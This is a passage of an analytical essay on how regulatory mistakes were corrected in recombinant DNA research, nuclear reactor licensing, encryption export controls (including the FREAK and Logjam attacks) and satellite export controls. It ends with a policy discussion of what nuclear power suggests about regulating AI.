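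None of this required a vote in Congress, though it nearly did. Members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some of which would have stopped the research or licensed laboratories, but none reached the floor of either chamber. Cook-Deegan uses gene therapy to show how a statute can make later corrections harder. In the 1980s the NIH committee announced that it would not "at present" consider proposals to make inheritable changes to human DNA, so it could reopen the question with another announcement. Germany made such changes a crime, and only its parliament can lift the ban.

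A rule can also remain in force after the people with the power to relax it are gone. American regulations allowed federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation only after review by an ethics board. The board lost its budget in 1980 and was not replaced, so the review requirement became a ban on federal funding that lasted until 1993.

### Whether the evidence justified the change

The NIH supported experiments to measure the risks, but its own rules made them harder to do. In his memoir, Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Opponents of the research also sued to block the best-known risk study, in which the NIH scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into bacteria. In March 1978 a federal court refused to block the study.

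The team also needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was by itself. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective at infecting mice than the whole virus. Mice that ate the DNA did not become infected. These results were reassuring about accidental swallowing, but tests of one mouse virus could not establish the risk from every gene.

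Critics accused the NIH of choosing a test that it expected to pass. Grist, an environmental magazine, quotes scientists at a planning meeting who worried that experiments with known disease germs would be politically unwise. It also reports that some test animals developed tumours and that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. The publication claim looks wrong, since the team published its hamster tumour tests in *Science* in 1979. The complaint about the choice of test is harder to dismiss. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that governments, companies and scientists settled the dispute by asserting their interests and left the technical problems unresolved.

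Wright may be correct about the motives, but later experience supports the 1979 decision to relax the rules. By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. Still, the people who made the decision had much less experience to go on. If the technique had been dangerous, the same scientists would have wanted the same changes, and a quick procedure would have helped them make the mistake of permitting it.

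### Who gained from the delay

The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows how little foreign competitors gained. In 1978 Walter Gilbert of Harvard took his team to England to try. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that only Britain's less stringent rules made the experiment possible. But in the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalled working in a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment, where he had to shower on the way in and out. Britain had given him access to a suitable laboratory more than it had freed him from precautions. After a month the team found that stray rat DNA had contaminated its material and that the gene they had copied was for rat insulin, not human insulin.

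Genentech, a new company near San Francisco, won. Its scientists built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, which let them avoid the strictest containment rules. Trevor Klee argues in his newsletter that the rules helped Genentech by scaring off large companies and slowing university laboratories. If so, the guidelines moved some of the gains from some Americans to others.

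Foreign scientists had few chances to overtake the Americans because their own governments were also cautious. *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, from the National Library of Medicine, reports that Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow the NIH guidelines. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* says that European scientific bodies compared the American and British systems and left the choice to each country. Walters adds that governments later relaxed their rules roughly in parallel.

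Competition between American laboratories did cause trouble. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, at the University of California, San Francisco, misunderstood the NIH rule and used a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. After his laboratory learned of the mistake, he destroyed the bacteria and copied the rat insulin gene again using a certified plasmid, which Cook-Deegan describes as inferior and less safe. The laboratory still announced its success that May. The NIH certified the original plasmid in July, but lawyers were arguing about the episode in a patent case nearly twenty years later.

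Walters estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines set research back by two or three years at most, and he thinks the caution was arguably prudent given what people knew in 1975. The field recovered almost completely. Scientists kept their skills, and American companies led the new industry. Someone who considers the rules a mistake could accept Walters's estimate and still regret the delay to new medicines.

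One newspaper commentary, preserved by the National Library of Medicine, praised the guidelines and said everyone would have been better off if nuclear engineers had been as cautious. Many people now think too much caution harmed nuclear power.

### How a reactor got its licence

Until 1989 an American utility building a reactor had to apply for a construction permit with a preliminary design, and then for an operating licence when the plant was well under way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, could order changes at any stage if it judged that they would add substantial protection. Engineers were often still designing a plant while workers built it, so a new requirement could force them to rip out finished work.

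Several of these requirements followed accidents. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables that controlled the reactors while checking for air leaks with a candle. The NRC then made operators separate and protect their cables, even at plants where the cables were already installed. It imposed many more changes after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979.

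Requiring two licences also meant that a utility could finish a plant and be unable to use it. The Long Island Lighting Company completed its Shoreham plant in New York in the 1980s for about $6 billion. It never ran the plant commercially, largely because local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan.

Operators must also keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which means reducing them below the legal limit if they can do so at a reasonable cost. ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. The engineer Jack Devanney argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that nuclear power can never become cheap under such a standard, because if a plant costs less than its competitors, its owner can afford more protection, so more protection seems reasonable.

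In principle, a dollar limit on spending per unit of radiation avoided would prevent this. In 1975 the commission told designers to add equipment against routine releases when it would cost less than $1,000 per person-rem (a unit of radiation dose summed across a population) avoided. A device that cost $500,000 and avoided 100 person-rem would cost $5,000 per person-rem, so the designer could leave it out. But this test covered only routine releases, and much of the expense in the 1970s came from precautions against accidents, which had no such limit.

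### Why the plants cost so much

Nobody disputes that costs rose steeply. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), compared estimated and actual costs for 75 American plants begun between 1966 and 1977. On average, a plant cost 207% more than its owner had predicted, or about three times the estimate. The overrun was 109% for plants begun in 1966 and 1967 and 281% for those begun in 1974 and 1975. These figures exclude interest on loans.

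In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the energy economist Charles Komanoff found that the cost of building a nuclear plant rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978 after adjusting for inflation, compared with 68% for a coal plant. He blamed much of the increase on safety standards. In his view, regulators tightened these standards partly because the industry was growing. With more reactors, each one had to be safer to keep the total risk from rising.

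The physicist Bernard Cohen concluded in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that regulation had quadrupled the cost of building a nuclear plant. Large plants finished in the early 1970s typically cost $170 million, while plants of the same size finished in 1983 averaged $1.7 billion. Consumer prices rose only 2.2-fold between 1973 and 1983, so the real increase was about 4.5-fold. Cohen reported that new requirements had added 41% to the steel in a plant and 27% to the concrete, and had helped stretch construction from about seven years to twelve.

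How much of this to blame on regulation depends partly on how one treats interest. If a utility spends money evenly over T years and borrows at an annual rate r, the finished plant costs

(e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

times the price of the work itself. With illustrative rates of 6% and 12%, the multipliers are:

| Construction time | Interest at 6% | Interest at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1.20 | 1.46 |
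| 12 years | 1.46 | 2.24 |

Doubling either the time or the interest rate raises the cost by about 22%. Doubling both raises it by 86%, much more than the two separate increases added together. In the late 1970s, construction was taking longer just as interest rates rose sharply. A rule that caused a delay therefore did far more financial damage than it would have in 1965, and that damage cannot be divided cleanly between the NRC and the bond market. High rates also partly reflect inflation, so the real increase was smaller than the table shows.

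*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examines five decades of American data and attributes much of the rise in cost to construction itself. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. In recent projects, workers were as little as a thirteenth as productive as the industry had expected. Some soft costs result from regulation, because somebody has to supervise and document every safety-related weld. The findings therefore reduce the NRC's share of the blame but don't show how large it is.

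Evidence from other countries is also inconclusive. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. This suggests that reactors need not become more expensive as a country builds more of them. But Arnulf Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that costs rose in France too, although one state-owned utility built standard designs with steady political support.

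Utilities also had less reason to build reactors after the 1973 oil crisis. Before the crisis, American demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year, doubling every decade. Growth then fell by more than half, and utilities cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Later events are the best evidence that rules were not the only obstacle. In 1989 the NRC introduced a single licence for building and operating a plant, which removed the risk that had ruined Shoreham. No utility applied for one until 2007. The NRC approved 14 reactors under the new system, and utilities completed two of them. The owners of most of the others decided the reactors could not compete with cheap natural gas. In South Carolina, the owners of two more abandoned construction in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

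### The attempt at reversal

Congress tried again in 2019 with a law requiring the NRC to write a licensing system for new types of reactor. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lowered licensing fees and created prizes for new technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). The Act also required the commission to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power.

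On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered a much faster overhaul. According to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the NRC had 18 months to rewrite its regulations completely. In future it would have at most 18 months to decide on a licence for a new reactor, and 12 months to decide whether an old one could keep operating. Trump also told it to replace the linear no-threshold model and ALARA with "science-based" limits. The order blamed the commission for a long decline. Regulators authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation.

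The instruction on radiation is the most scientifically disputed part. In 2006 a committee of the National Academies reviewed the evidence on low doses and concluded that the linear no-threshold model fitted it best. Critics reply that the effects of very low doses are too small to measure, so the model's predictions for those doses are assumptions. They may be right that regulators spend too much on tiny doses, but a government can cap that spending without deciding that the doses are harmless.

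By November 2026 the NRC had changed a good deal. In March, about 21 months before the legal deadline, it finished Part 53, the licensing system that Congress had requested in 2019. On 22 October, a month before the 18-month deadline of 23 November set by Trump's order, it finished a rule that lets companies reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes this as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

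Another rule, published on 3 November, speeds up hearings at which the public can challenge a licence. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), hearings must end within 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on the complexity of the application. They no longer have to wait for the NRC's staff to finish reviewing the design. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the commission dropped its plan to make challengers argue the merits of an objection before deciding whether to hear it. Neither autumn rule changes the safety standards reactors must meet, so neither carries out the most radical part of the order.

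The reversal could also lead to mistakes. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC is losing staff unusually fast and that the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more positions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks" and would replace them with "interns and fellows". Even if the old rules were too strict, a regulator with fewer experts and tighter deadlines is more likely to miss a dangerous flaw. Three Mile Island also suggests that another serious accident would bring strict rules back.

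### What a new rule cannot bring back

The results so far show that an industry can be slow to recover after rules are repealed. POWER reports that in the year after Trump's order the NRC renewed 18 operating licences, covering about 17 gigawatts (GW) of existing capacity, and approved the restart of a closed plant in Michigan. Its main achievement in new construction was a permit for one advanced reactor, which TerraPower is developing in Wyoming.

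Trump's goal is to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 GW in 2024 to 400 GW by 2050. That requires adding an average of 12 GW a year for 25 years, even if no existing plant closes. The two reactors that Georgia Power and its partners completed at the Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024 produce about 1.1 GW each, so the country would need to finish about eleven reactors of that size every year. Vogtle was seven years late and cost around $35 billion, compared with an early estimate of about $14 billion.

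Vogtle went badly partly because Americans had largely stopped building reactors. Welders, inspectors and managers learn nuclear work on nuclear projects, and after a three-decade gap most of those who had built the last generation of reactors had retired. Suppliers had closed or moved into other businesses, and few factories in the world can forge the largest reactor vessels. Vogtle trained thousands of workers, but no other large nuclear project was ready to hire them when it ended.

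Foreign competitors took advantage of the gap in American reactor construction. The AP1000, the American design used at Vogtle, entered service in China in 2018, five years before it did in Georgia, and Chinese companies have since developed their own versions. Of the 52 reactors on which construction had begun worldwide since 2017, 48 used Chinese or Russian designs, according to the International Energy Agency's *The Path to a New Era for Nuclear Energy* (2025).

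Russia also gained an advantage in fuel. TerraPower's reactor needs uranium that is more highly enriched than the fuel ordinary plants use, and in 2022 a Russian company was the only commercial supplier. After Russia invaded Ukraine, TerraPower announced a delay of at least two years. Trump's orders in May 2025 therefore also aimed to expand American enrichment. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reported that some of the planned reactors would power AI data centres. Competition with China and Russia has given Washington a strong reason to change its rules, but it has also made it harder for the United States to regain its lost position, because foreign buyers already have other experienced suppliers.

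### Years for one, decades for the other

The biologists could correct their rules faster partly because they could learn faster. They could test a suspected hazard in mice within months, whereas nuclear regulators can't measure the rate of serious accidents by experiment. To show with 95% confidence that such accidents happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, a regulator would need about 30,000 such years without one, which would take a fleet of 100 reactors three centuries. In the meantime, regulators have to rely on calculations, which a single accident can discredit, as happened in 1979.

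Scientists who wanted the rules changed also had more influence than utilities did. Researchers who used recombinant DNA sat on the committee that advised on the guidelines, and after 1979 the committee could recommend a change at its next meeting. Utilities had to deal with an independent commission, formal rulemaking, lawsuits and conditions in each plant's licence. Many also lost interest once demand weakened, since a company that doesn't plan to build reactors has little reason to spend years fighting over licensing.

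But I would give the most weight to how much each industry had to rebuild. Ullrich could destroy his bacteria in March and still announce the same discovery in May. A utility that cancelled a reactor lost years of work and dismissed its builders. Even if the NRC had adopted perfect rules in 1985, I doubt many utilities would have returned, because borrowing was expensive, demand for electricity was weak and manufacturers had no new reactor orders. The Collingridge dilemma treats entrenchment as an obstacle to controlling a technology, but entrenchment can also protect the technology's rivals, as it did here because the country had by then built its electricity supply around other fuels.

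This makes it hard to say how long the regulatory mistake itself lasted. If the mistake was the two-step licence, the NRC corrected it in 1989. If it was the whole approach to radiation and safety, correcting it took about half a century. Groups that oppose the new rules, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, do not accept that the country is correcting a mistake.

### Nuclear power as a warning about AI

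Opponents of AI regulation often cite nuclear power as an example of the harm caution can do. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen called the failure to deploy it widely "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He blamed the precautionary principle, the idea that people should prove a technology safe before using it, and argued that slowing AI would also cause deaths.

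The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a more cautious version of the argument in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). He wrote that activists of the 1970s were sure they were saving the world from nuclear power, but that by making it more expensive they increased fossil fuel use and helped cause climate change. He sees their example as a reason for people who want to stop AI to doubt themselves.

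Scott Alexander accepted the point about nuclear power but denied that it applies to AI. In *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), he compared new technologies to gambles. A gambler with good odds should bet often but never stake everything, because one loss would end the game. Suppose a society tries 20 technologies, each with a 5% chance of going badly wrong. If it can survive the failures, it can expect about one disaster and 19 successes, which may be well worth it. If any failure would be fatal, its chance of surviving all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Alexander considered nuclear reactors a survivable gamble, since even several more accidents like Chernobyl would have left most of the world intact, but he feared that advanced AI might not be survivable.

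Some supporters of slowing AI find the nuclear story mildly encouraging. After 1978, American utilities started almost no new reactors for decades. The economy kept growing, with most of the progress coming from other industries, although someone who foresaw the halt in 1978 might have expected economic collapse. On this view, a country can hold back one technology for a long time at a bearable economic cost and without a police state to enforce the rules.

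The damage was still large. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by 2009, mostly by replacing coal. Where utilities burned coal instead of completing reactors, people died who might have lived, and no reform in 2026 can undo those deaths. Calling the damage "not catastrophic" means only that it was limited and that the survivors could change policy.

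Whether a mistaken restriction on AI would have similar limits depends on whether a lead in AI can become permanent, which is disputed. China and Russia now build most new reactors, but their lead has not let them stop the United States from starting again. AI may help its owner design a better system within months, which a reactor does not do. Apart from that possibility, AI looks easier to restart than nuclear power, because developers can copy programs and published methods almost at once. Laws with built-in reviews could help legislators notice an error before the engineers leave, but they would not help build the chip factories and power stations that AI also needs.

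## American export controls on encryption and satellites

Foreign reactor builders moved ahead after American utilities had stopped ordering reactors, but American companies were still the world's leading sellers of encryption software and commercial satellites when their government restricted exports. Foreign companies then took some of their customers. Washington later reversed both controls, freeing most encryption about eight years after it set a limit for exported software, but taking almost sixteen years to do the same for satellites.

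### Software on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and American law still treated it as a military technology in the early 1990s. The State Department licensed most encryption exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for selling weapons abroad. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that encryption was on the US Munitions List, which covers goods that are "inherently military in character".

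Banks, online shops and ordinary computer users wanted encryption too. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did not want American companies to supply the world with codes it could not break. As a compromise, from 1992 software companies could get quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. According to Computerwoche's *Porn out, encryption in*, this limit stayed in place until 1996. Federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann under the same rules after copies of PGP, his free program for encrypting email, spread abroad over the internet. They dropped the case after three years.

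A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A machine that tests a billion keys a second needs at most about 18 minutes to find a 40-bit key, 2.3 years for a 56-bit key, and roughly 10^22 years for a 128-bit key. To comply with the export controls, Netscape, whose browser made secure shopping on the web practical, published a 128-bit edition for Americans and a 40-bit edition for everyone else. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the foreign edition in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

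On 15 November 1996, President Clinton issued an executive order moving commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, which regulates goods with both civilian and military uses and gives more weight to trade. But the new rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (Federal Register, 1996), published six weeks later, allowed companies to export 56-bit products only if they committed to "key recovery", a system of spare keys that would let the police read encrypted messages. According to FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle*, companies had two years to carry out this commitment, and they could not export products with longer keys until those products had key recovery.

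Foreign customers had little reason to want a product that let the authorities recover their encryption keys. The 56-bit limit was also losing its value. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. That September the government stopped requiring key recovery for 56-bit exports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government allowed companies in January 2000 to sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a technical review, and in October it eased the rules again for 23 countries, including the members of the European Union.

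The government never called the old limit a mistake. The Commerce Department's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control* claimed that the new policy would continue to serve law enforcement and national security as well as privacy and commerce. The NSA's defenders can also point out that much of the world's encrypted web traffic was easy to read for several years. How useful that was depends on intercepted messages that remain secret.

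### Foreign products, lobbyists and judges

The limit could keep strong encryption from foreigners only if they could not get it elsewhere, so foreign products did the most to weaken the case for the limit. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, and at least 167 of those products used strong encryption. The German company Brokat sold banks an add-on that gave the foreign editions of American browsers full-strength encryption. In Australia, Eric Young helped write a free encryption library that later became OpenSSL, which much of the web came to rely on.

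American software companies cited these rivals in Congress, where their allies introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), three House committees approved versions that would have loosened the controls, but the Armed Services Committee and another committee approved much more restrictive ones. The bill never became law, but in September 1999, while it was still before the House, the administration announced changes that gave the companies most of what they wanted.

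When the government relaxed its encryption export controls in January 2000, the courts had not settled whether the controls violated freedom of speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that requiring a licence for source code violated his. A federal appeals panel agreed in May 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. In April 2000, another appeals court revived a similar lawsuit by Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor. According to the Congressional Research Service, the outcome of such cases generally depended on whether judges saw code as a form of expression or as a working device.

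No final judgment or act of Congress forced the administration to change the rule, but the threat of both probably mattered, since a defeat in court might have ended the government's power to license encryption software. Foreign encryption products made both threats harder to resist. These products also help to explain why key recovery failed, since it could have worked only if customers had no alternative.

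The controls did little lasting commercial damage to American companies, but they did lasting damage to the software itself. American companies continued to dominate browsers and operating systems, and once they could sell strong encryption abroad, foreign customers no longer needed an add-on to get it. Brokat went bankrupt in the technology crash of 2001.

### Old keys in new browsers

Two computers can communicate securely only if they use the same encryption method. Engineers had therefore built weak "export-grade" modes into SSL and its successor TLS, the protocol behind the padlock symbol in a browser, to let American servers communicate with foreign software. After 2000, new products no longer needed these modes, but old products that relied on them were still in use, and removing the modes might have cut off some customers. Many programmers and server operators left the modes in place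 for fifteen years.

On 3 March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, short for Factoring RSA Export Keys. RSA is a method of setting up a secure connection whose strength depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. The export rules had held that number to 512 bits. Alex Halderman and Vanessa Teague describe the attack in *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015):

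1. A browser contacts a server and lists the encryption methods it supports.
2. An attacker on the network intercepts the list and asks the server for export-grade RSA instead.
3. A server that still supports this mode replies with a 512-bit key.
4. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the weak key, although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker factors the 512-bit number and can then read or alter what passes between the two.

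Researchers first publicly factored a 512-bit RSA number in August 1999, which took months of work and hundreds of computers. By 2015 anyone could do it in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing power. Many servers used the same 512-bit export key until they restarted, so an attacker could factor it in advance.

Researchers at the University of Michigan scanned servers and found that more than a third of those with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable to FREAK when it became public. One of the vulnerable websites belonged to the NSA. Halderman and Teague found that an online election in New South Wales, Australia, was exposed through an outside server that collected visitor statistics. They showed that an attacker could have interfered with votes, but not that anyone had done so.

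Logjam, which researchers disclosed that May, exploited a flaw in TLS itself. It targeted Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two computers agree on a prime number p and a base g. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of g^a after division by p, and the other does the same with a secret b. Each can then compute the remainder of g^(ab), but an eavesdropper has to recover a or b first. Recovering either is hard when p is large, but the export version limited p to 512 bits.

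Most of the work in such an attack depends only on the prime p. *The problem of popular primes* (2016) explains that an attacker can therefore do that work once and use the results against every server with the same prime. Adrian, Halderman and colleagues spent a week on one 512-bit prime and could then break individual connections in about a minute. They found that 82% of vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime.

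*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the original paper on Logjam, found that the attack worked on 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular domains and on 3.4% of all web servers with trusted certificates. The share was higher for servers that pass mail to one another, at 14.8% according to Softpedia's *TLS Protocol Flawed, HTTPS Connections Susceptible to FREAK-Like Attack*. A separate scan, *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015), found more than a million mail servers that offered the 512-bit setting.

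Browser makers responded by rejecting such short keys, but servers stay in use longer than browsers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) surveyed websites and still checked for both weaknesses, 26 years after the export limit ended. Officials had designed the limit to keep foreigners' communications readable, but the weak modes it left behind exposed both foreigners and Americans to any attacker who knew how to use them.

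### A crash in China and a law in Washington

As it did with encryption, the government at first loosened export controls on commercial communications satellites, which relay television, telephone calls and data. The loosening continued through the Reagan, Bush and Clinton administrations, and by the end of 1996 the Commerce Department had taken over licensing the satellites. But on 15 February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed into a village near the launch site. Lamb (2005) reports in *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* that the crash killed or injured more than a hundred people.

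Insurers wanted to know what had gone wrong before they covered further launches. Engineers from Loral, which had built the satellite, helped the Chinese investigate. Engineers from Hughes, another American satellite maker, had done the same after two earlier failures. The State Department accused the companies of providing defence services without a licence. Loral later agreed to a $20 million penalty, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, agreed to one of $32 million.

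By 1998 this was a political scandal. Loral's chairman had been the largest personal donor to the Democrats in the 1996 campaign, and President Clinton had approved another Loral satellite for launch in China over prosecutors' objections. Congress added a clause to the annual defence bill that returned all communications satellites to the munitions list. Clinton opposed the clause but signed the bill on 17 October 1998, while the House was preparing to impeach him over the Monica Lewinsky affair. Lamb argues that impeachment left Clinton too weak to fight the clause. The transfer took effect in March 1999.

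Supporters of the law argued that a rocket and a nuclear missile use much the same technology, so help with one improves the other. Lamb agrees that the concern was legitimate but concludes that the help was marginal and that the Chinese could have got similar advice from Europeans. The remedy also didn't match the offence, since the companies had mainly shared knowledge about rockets and Congress responded by reclassifying satellites. Someone who thought the engineers had done serious harm could still have doubted that a Canadian broadcaster should need an arms licence.

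The State Department applied the law broadly, to components and even to basic research. It also had an unwritten "see-through" rule: an American part still counted as a munition when it was inside a foreign product. Orrick's *Statute Authorizes Satellite Export Control Reform* (2013) gives the example of a French-made satellite that needed an American arms licence because it contained an American transponder, a device that receives and retransmits signals.

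### Satellites without American parts

European makers could escape the see-through rule by leaving out American parts. Alcatel Space, a French company, adopted a policy of building such "ITAR-free" communications satellites in 2002, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*, and a Chinese rocket launched one in April 2005. Part of the attraction was the low price of Chinese launches. An American executive complained in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that his foreign competitors could use them and he could not. The Space Review reported in 2006 that Alcatel's market share had roughly doubled, to over 20%, and that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to the American rules since 1999.

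Suppliers of small parts lost business too. In 2012 and 2013 the Commerce Department surveyed the industry for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). One company turned down a chance to sell magnets to a Canadian producer because it could not tell whether the rules covered them. Another said of customers in allied countries, "We are the supplier of last choice." 128 respondents said export controls had helped create foreign competitors to their products.

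European companies had won customers by promising independence from the United States, but their ITAR-free satellites contained more American parts than the companies believed. In August 2013 SpaceNews reported that Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had stopped using its "unrestricted" label. American suppliers had been classifying munitions as ordinary commercial parts since about 2000.

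### How much of the fall the control caused

The first figures looked bad for American companies. Via Satellite (2000) reported that they had won 75% of satellite contracts from 1995 to 1999 but only 38% in early 2000. In December 2000, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) gave a trade association's figure of 45% and reported the cancellation of a $450 million contract in Singapore and a $75 million one in Canada. The estimates differ because they measure different things, but most show a steep fall.

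| Source | What it measures | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Via Satellite | New contracts | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (early 2000) |
| The Space Review | Commercial satellites | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (1999 to about 2005) |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| Lamb | Components | 90% (1995) | 56% (1999) |

The 1999 law cannot be the main cause of the fall in components, because it was in force for only the last nine months of the period. Lewis (2002), in *Preserving America’s Strength in Satellite Technology*, points to other causes. After the Cold War, Russian and American space companies turned to commercial customers, and governments in Europe, Japan, China and India decided to build up their own industries. The State Department also rejected the blame at the time, attributing the losses to foreign competition and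 technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, argues that the whole story is exaggerated. Companies record revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order, so the high American share of 1996 to 1998 came largely from satellites ordered under earlier State Department control. The telecommunications crash of 2001 hit American companies hard. By 2009 their share was approaching its old level, and in 2013 it reached 69%, although satellites were still on the munitions list.

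Hoffner's point about timing weakens the comparison of revenues, but it does not explain why new contracts dropped suddenly in 2000, before the crash. The earlier State Department control was also looser in practice than the version that began in 1999. And manufacturing revenue includes satellites that American companies build for their own government. Export rules do not reduce those sales, so a share of 69% does not show that foreign customers had returned. The control probably caused a real part of the fall, especially at the start, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from that of other causes.

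Estimates of the lost sales vary widely. The Commerce Department put them at $588 million a year for 2003 to 2006, and at $988 million to $2 billion in total for 2009 to 2012, or about $250 million to $500 million a year. The Aerospace Industries Association, a lobby group, claimed $21 billion for 1999 to 2009, as Spaceflight Now reported, or about $2 billion a year. Even the lower figures come from estimates by companies that wanted the rules changed. According to Hoffner, the losses from 2003 to 2006 equalled about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of its total revenue.

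### Fourteen years from complaint to repeal

Congress heard about the damage early. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Oversight of Satellite Export Controls* (2000) records the second hearing on the subject, held in June 2000. The first was in June 1999, three months after the new rules took effect. But the president could no longer act alone, because the 1998 law had taken away his power to decide which department's rules applied to satellites, a power he still had for other goods with civilian uses.

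President Obama ordered a review of export controls in 2009. In April 2012 the Departments of Defense and State gave Congress their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy*, which concludes that keeping widely available satellites on the munitions list hurt American manufacturers while "providing no noticeable benefit to national security". The State Department, which had once fought to keep control of satellite licensing, now asked Congress to let the president move these satellites off the list. Congress agreed in the defence act that Obama signed on 2 January 2013. The departments published draft rules that May and final rules on 13 May 2014. Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control that November, fifteen years and eight months after they had left it.

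The new rule largely ended the see-through problem for these satellites. But according to Foust's *Export control reform (almost) reaches the finish line*, some items that industry had hoped to remove stayed on the munitions list. Congress also kept the ban on sales to China, an exception that Hoffner thinks made repeal politically possible. Because of that ban, a European maker that wants to launch from China has almost as much reason to avoid American parts as it had in 2002.

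The remaining ban is easier to defend than the rule Congress repealed. Hwang and Weinstein's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, a CSET study covering several decades of satellite controls, found that the controls slowed rivals but could not keep a determined one out permanently, and that they lost their effect as the technology spread. A restriction on China might therefore have delayed it usefully, even if it reduced sales. The security benefit of treating a satellite for France as a weapon is much harder to identify.

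### Whether the industry recovered

In Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), William Reinsch, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department under Clinton, said the market share was "permanently lost". American companies have since become more dominant in space than they were in the 1990s. The number of American commercial satellites in orbit rose from 286 in 2016 to 4,741 in 2023, according to *Dual-Use Export Classifications* (Green, 2025).

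Most of that increase came from one company, SpaceX, which began launching its Starlink internet satellites in large numbers in 2019. SpaceX builds them for its own network and launches them on its own rockets from the United States, so it did not have to persuade a foreign operator to accept an American arms licence. Cheap reusable rockets explain its success much better than the 2014 rule. The control had damaged a different business, in which Loral and Hughes sold a small number of large, expensive satellites to telephone companies and broadcasters around the world.

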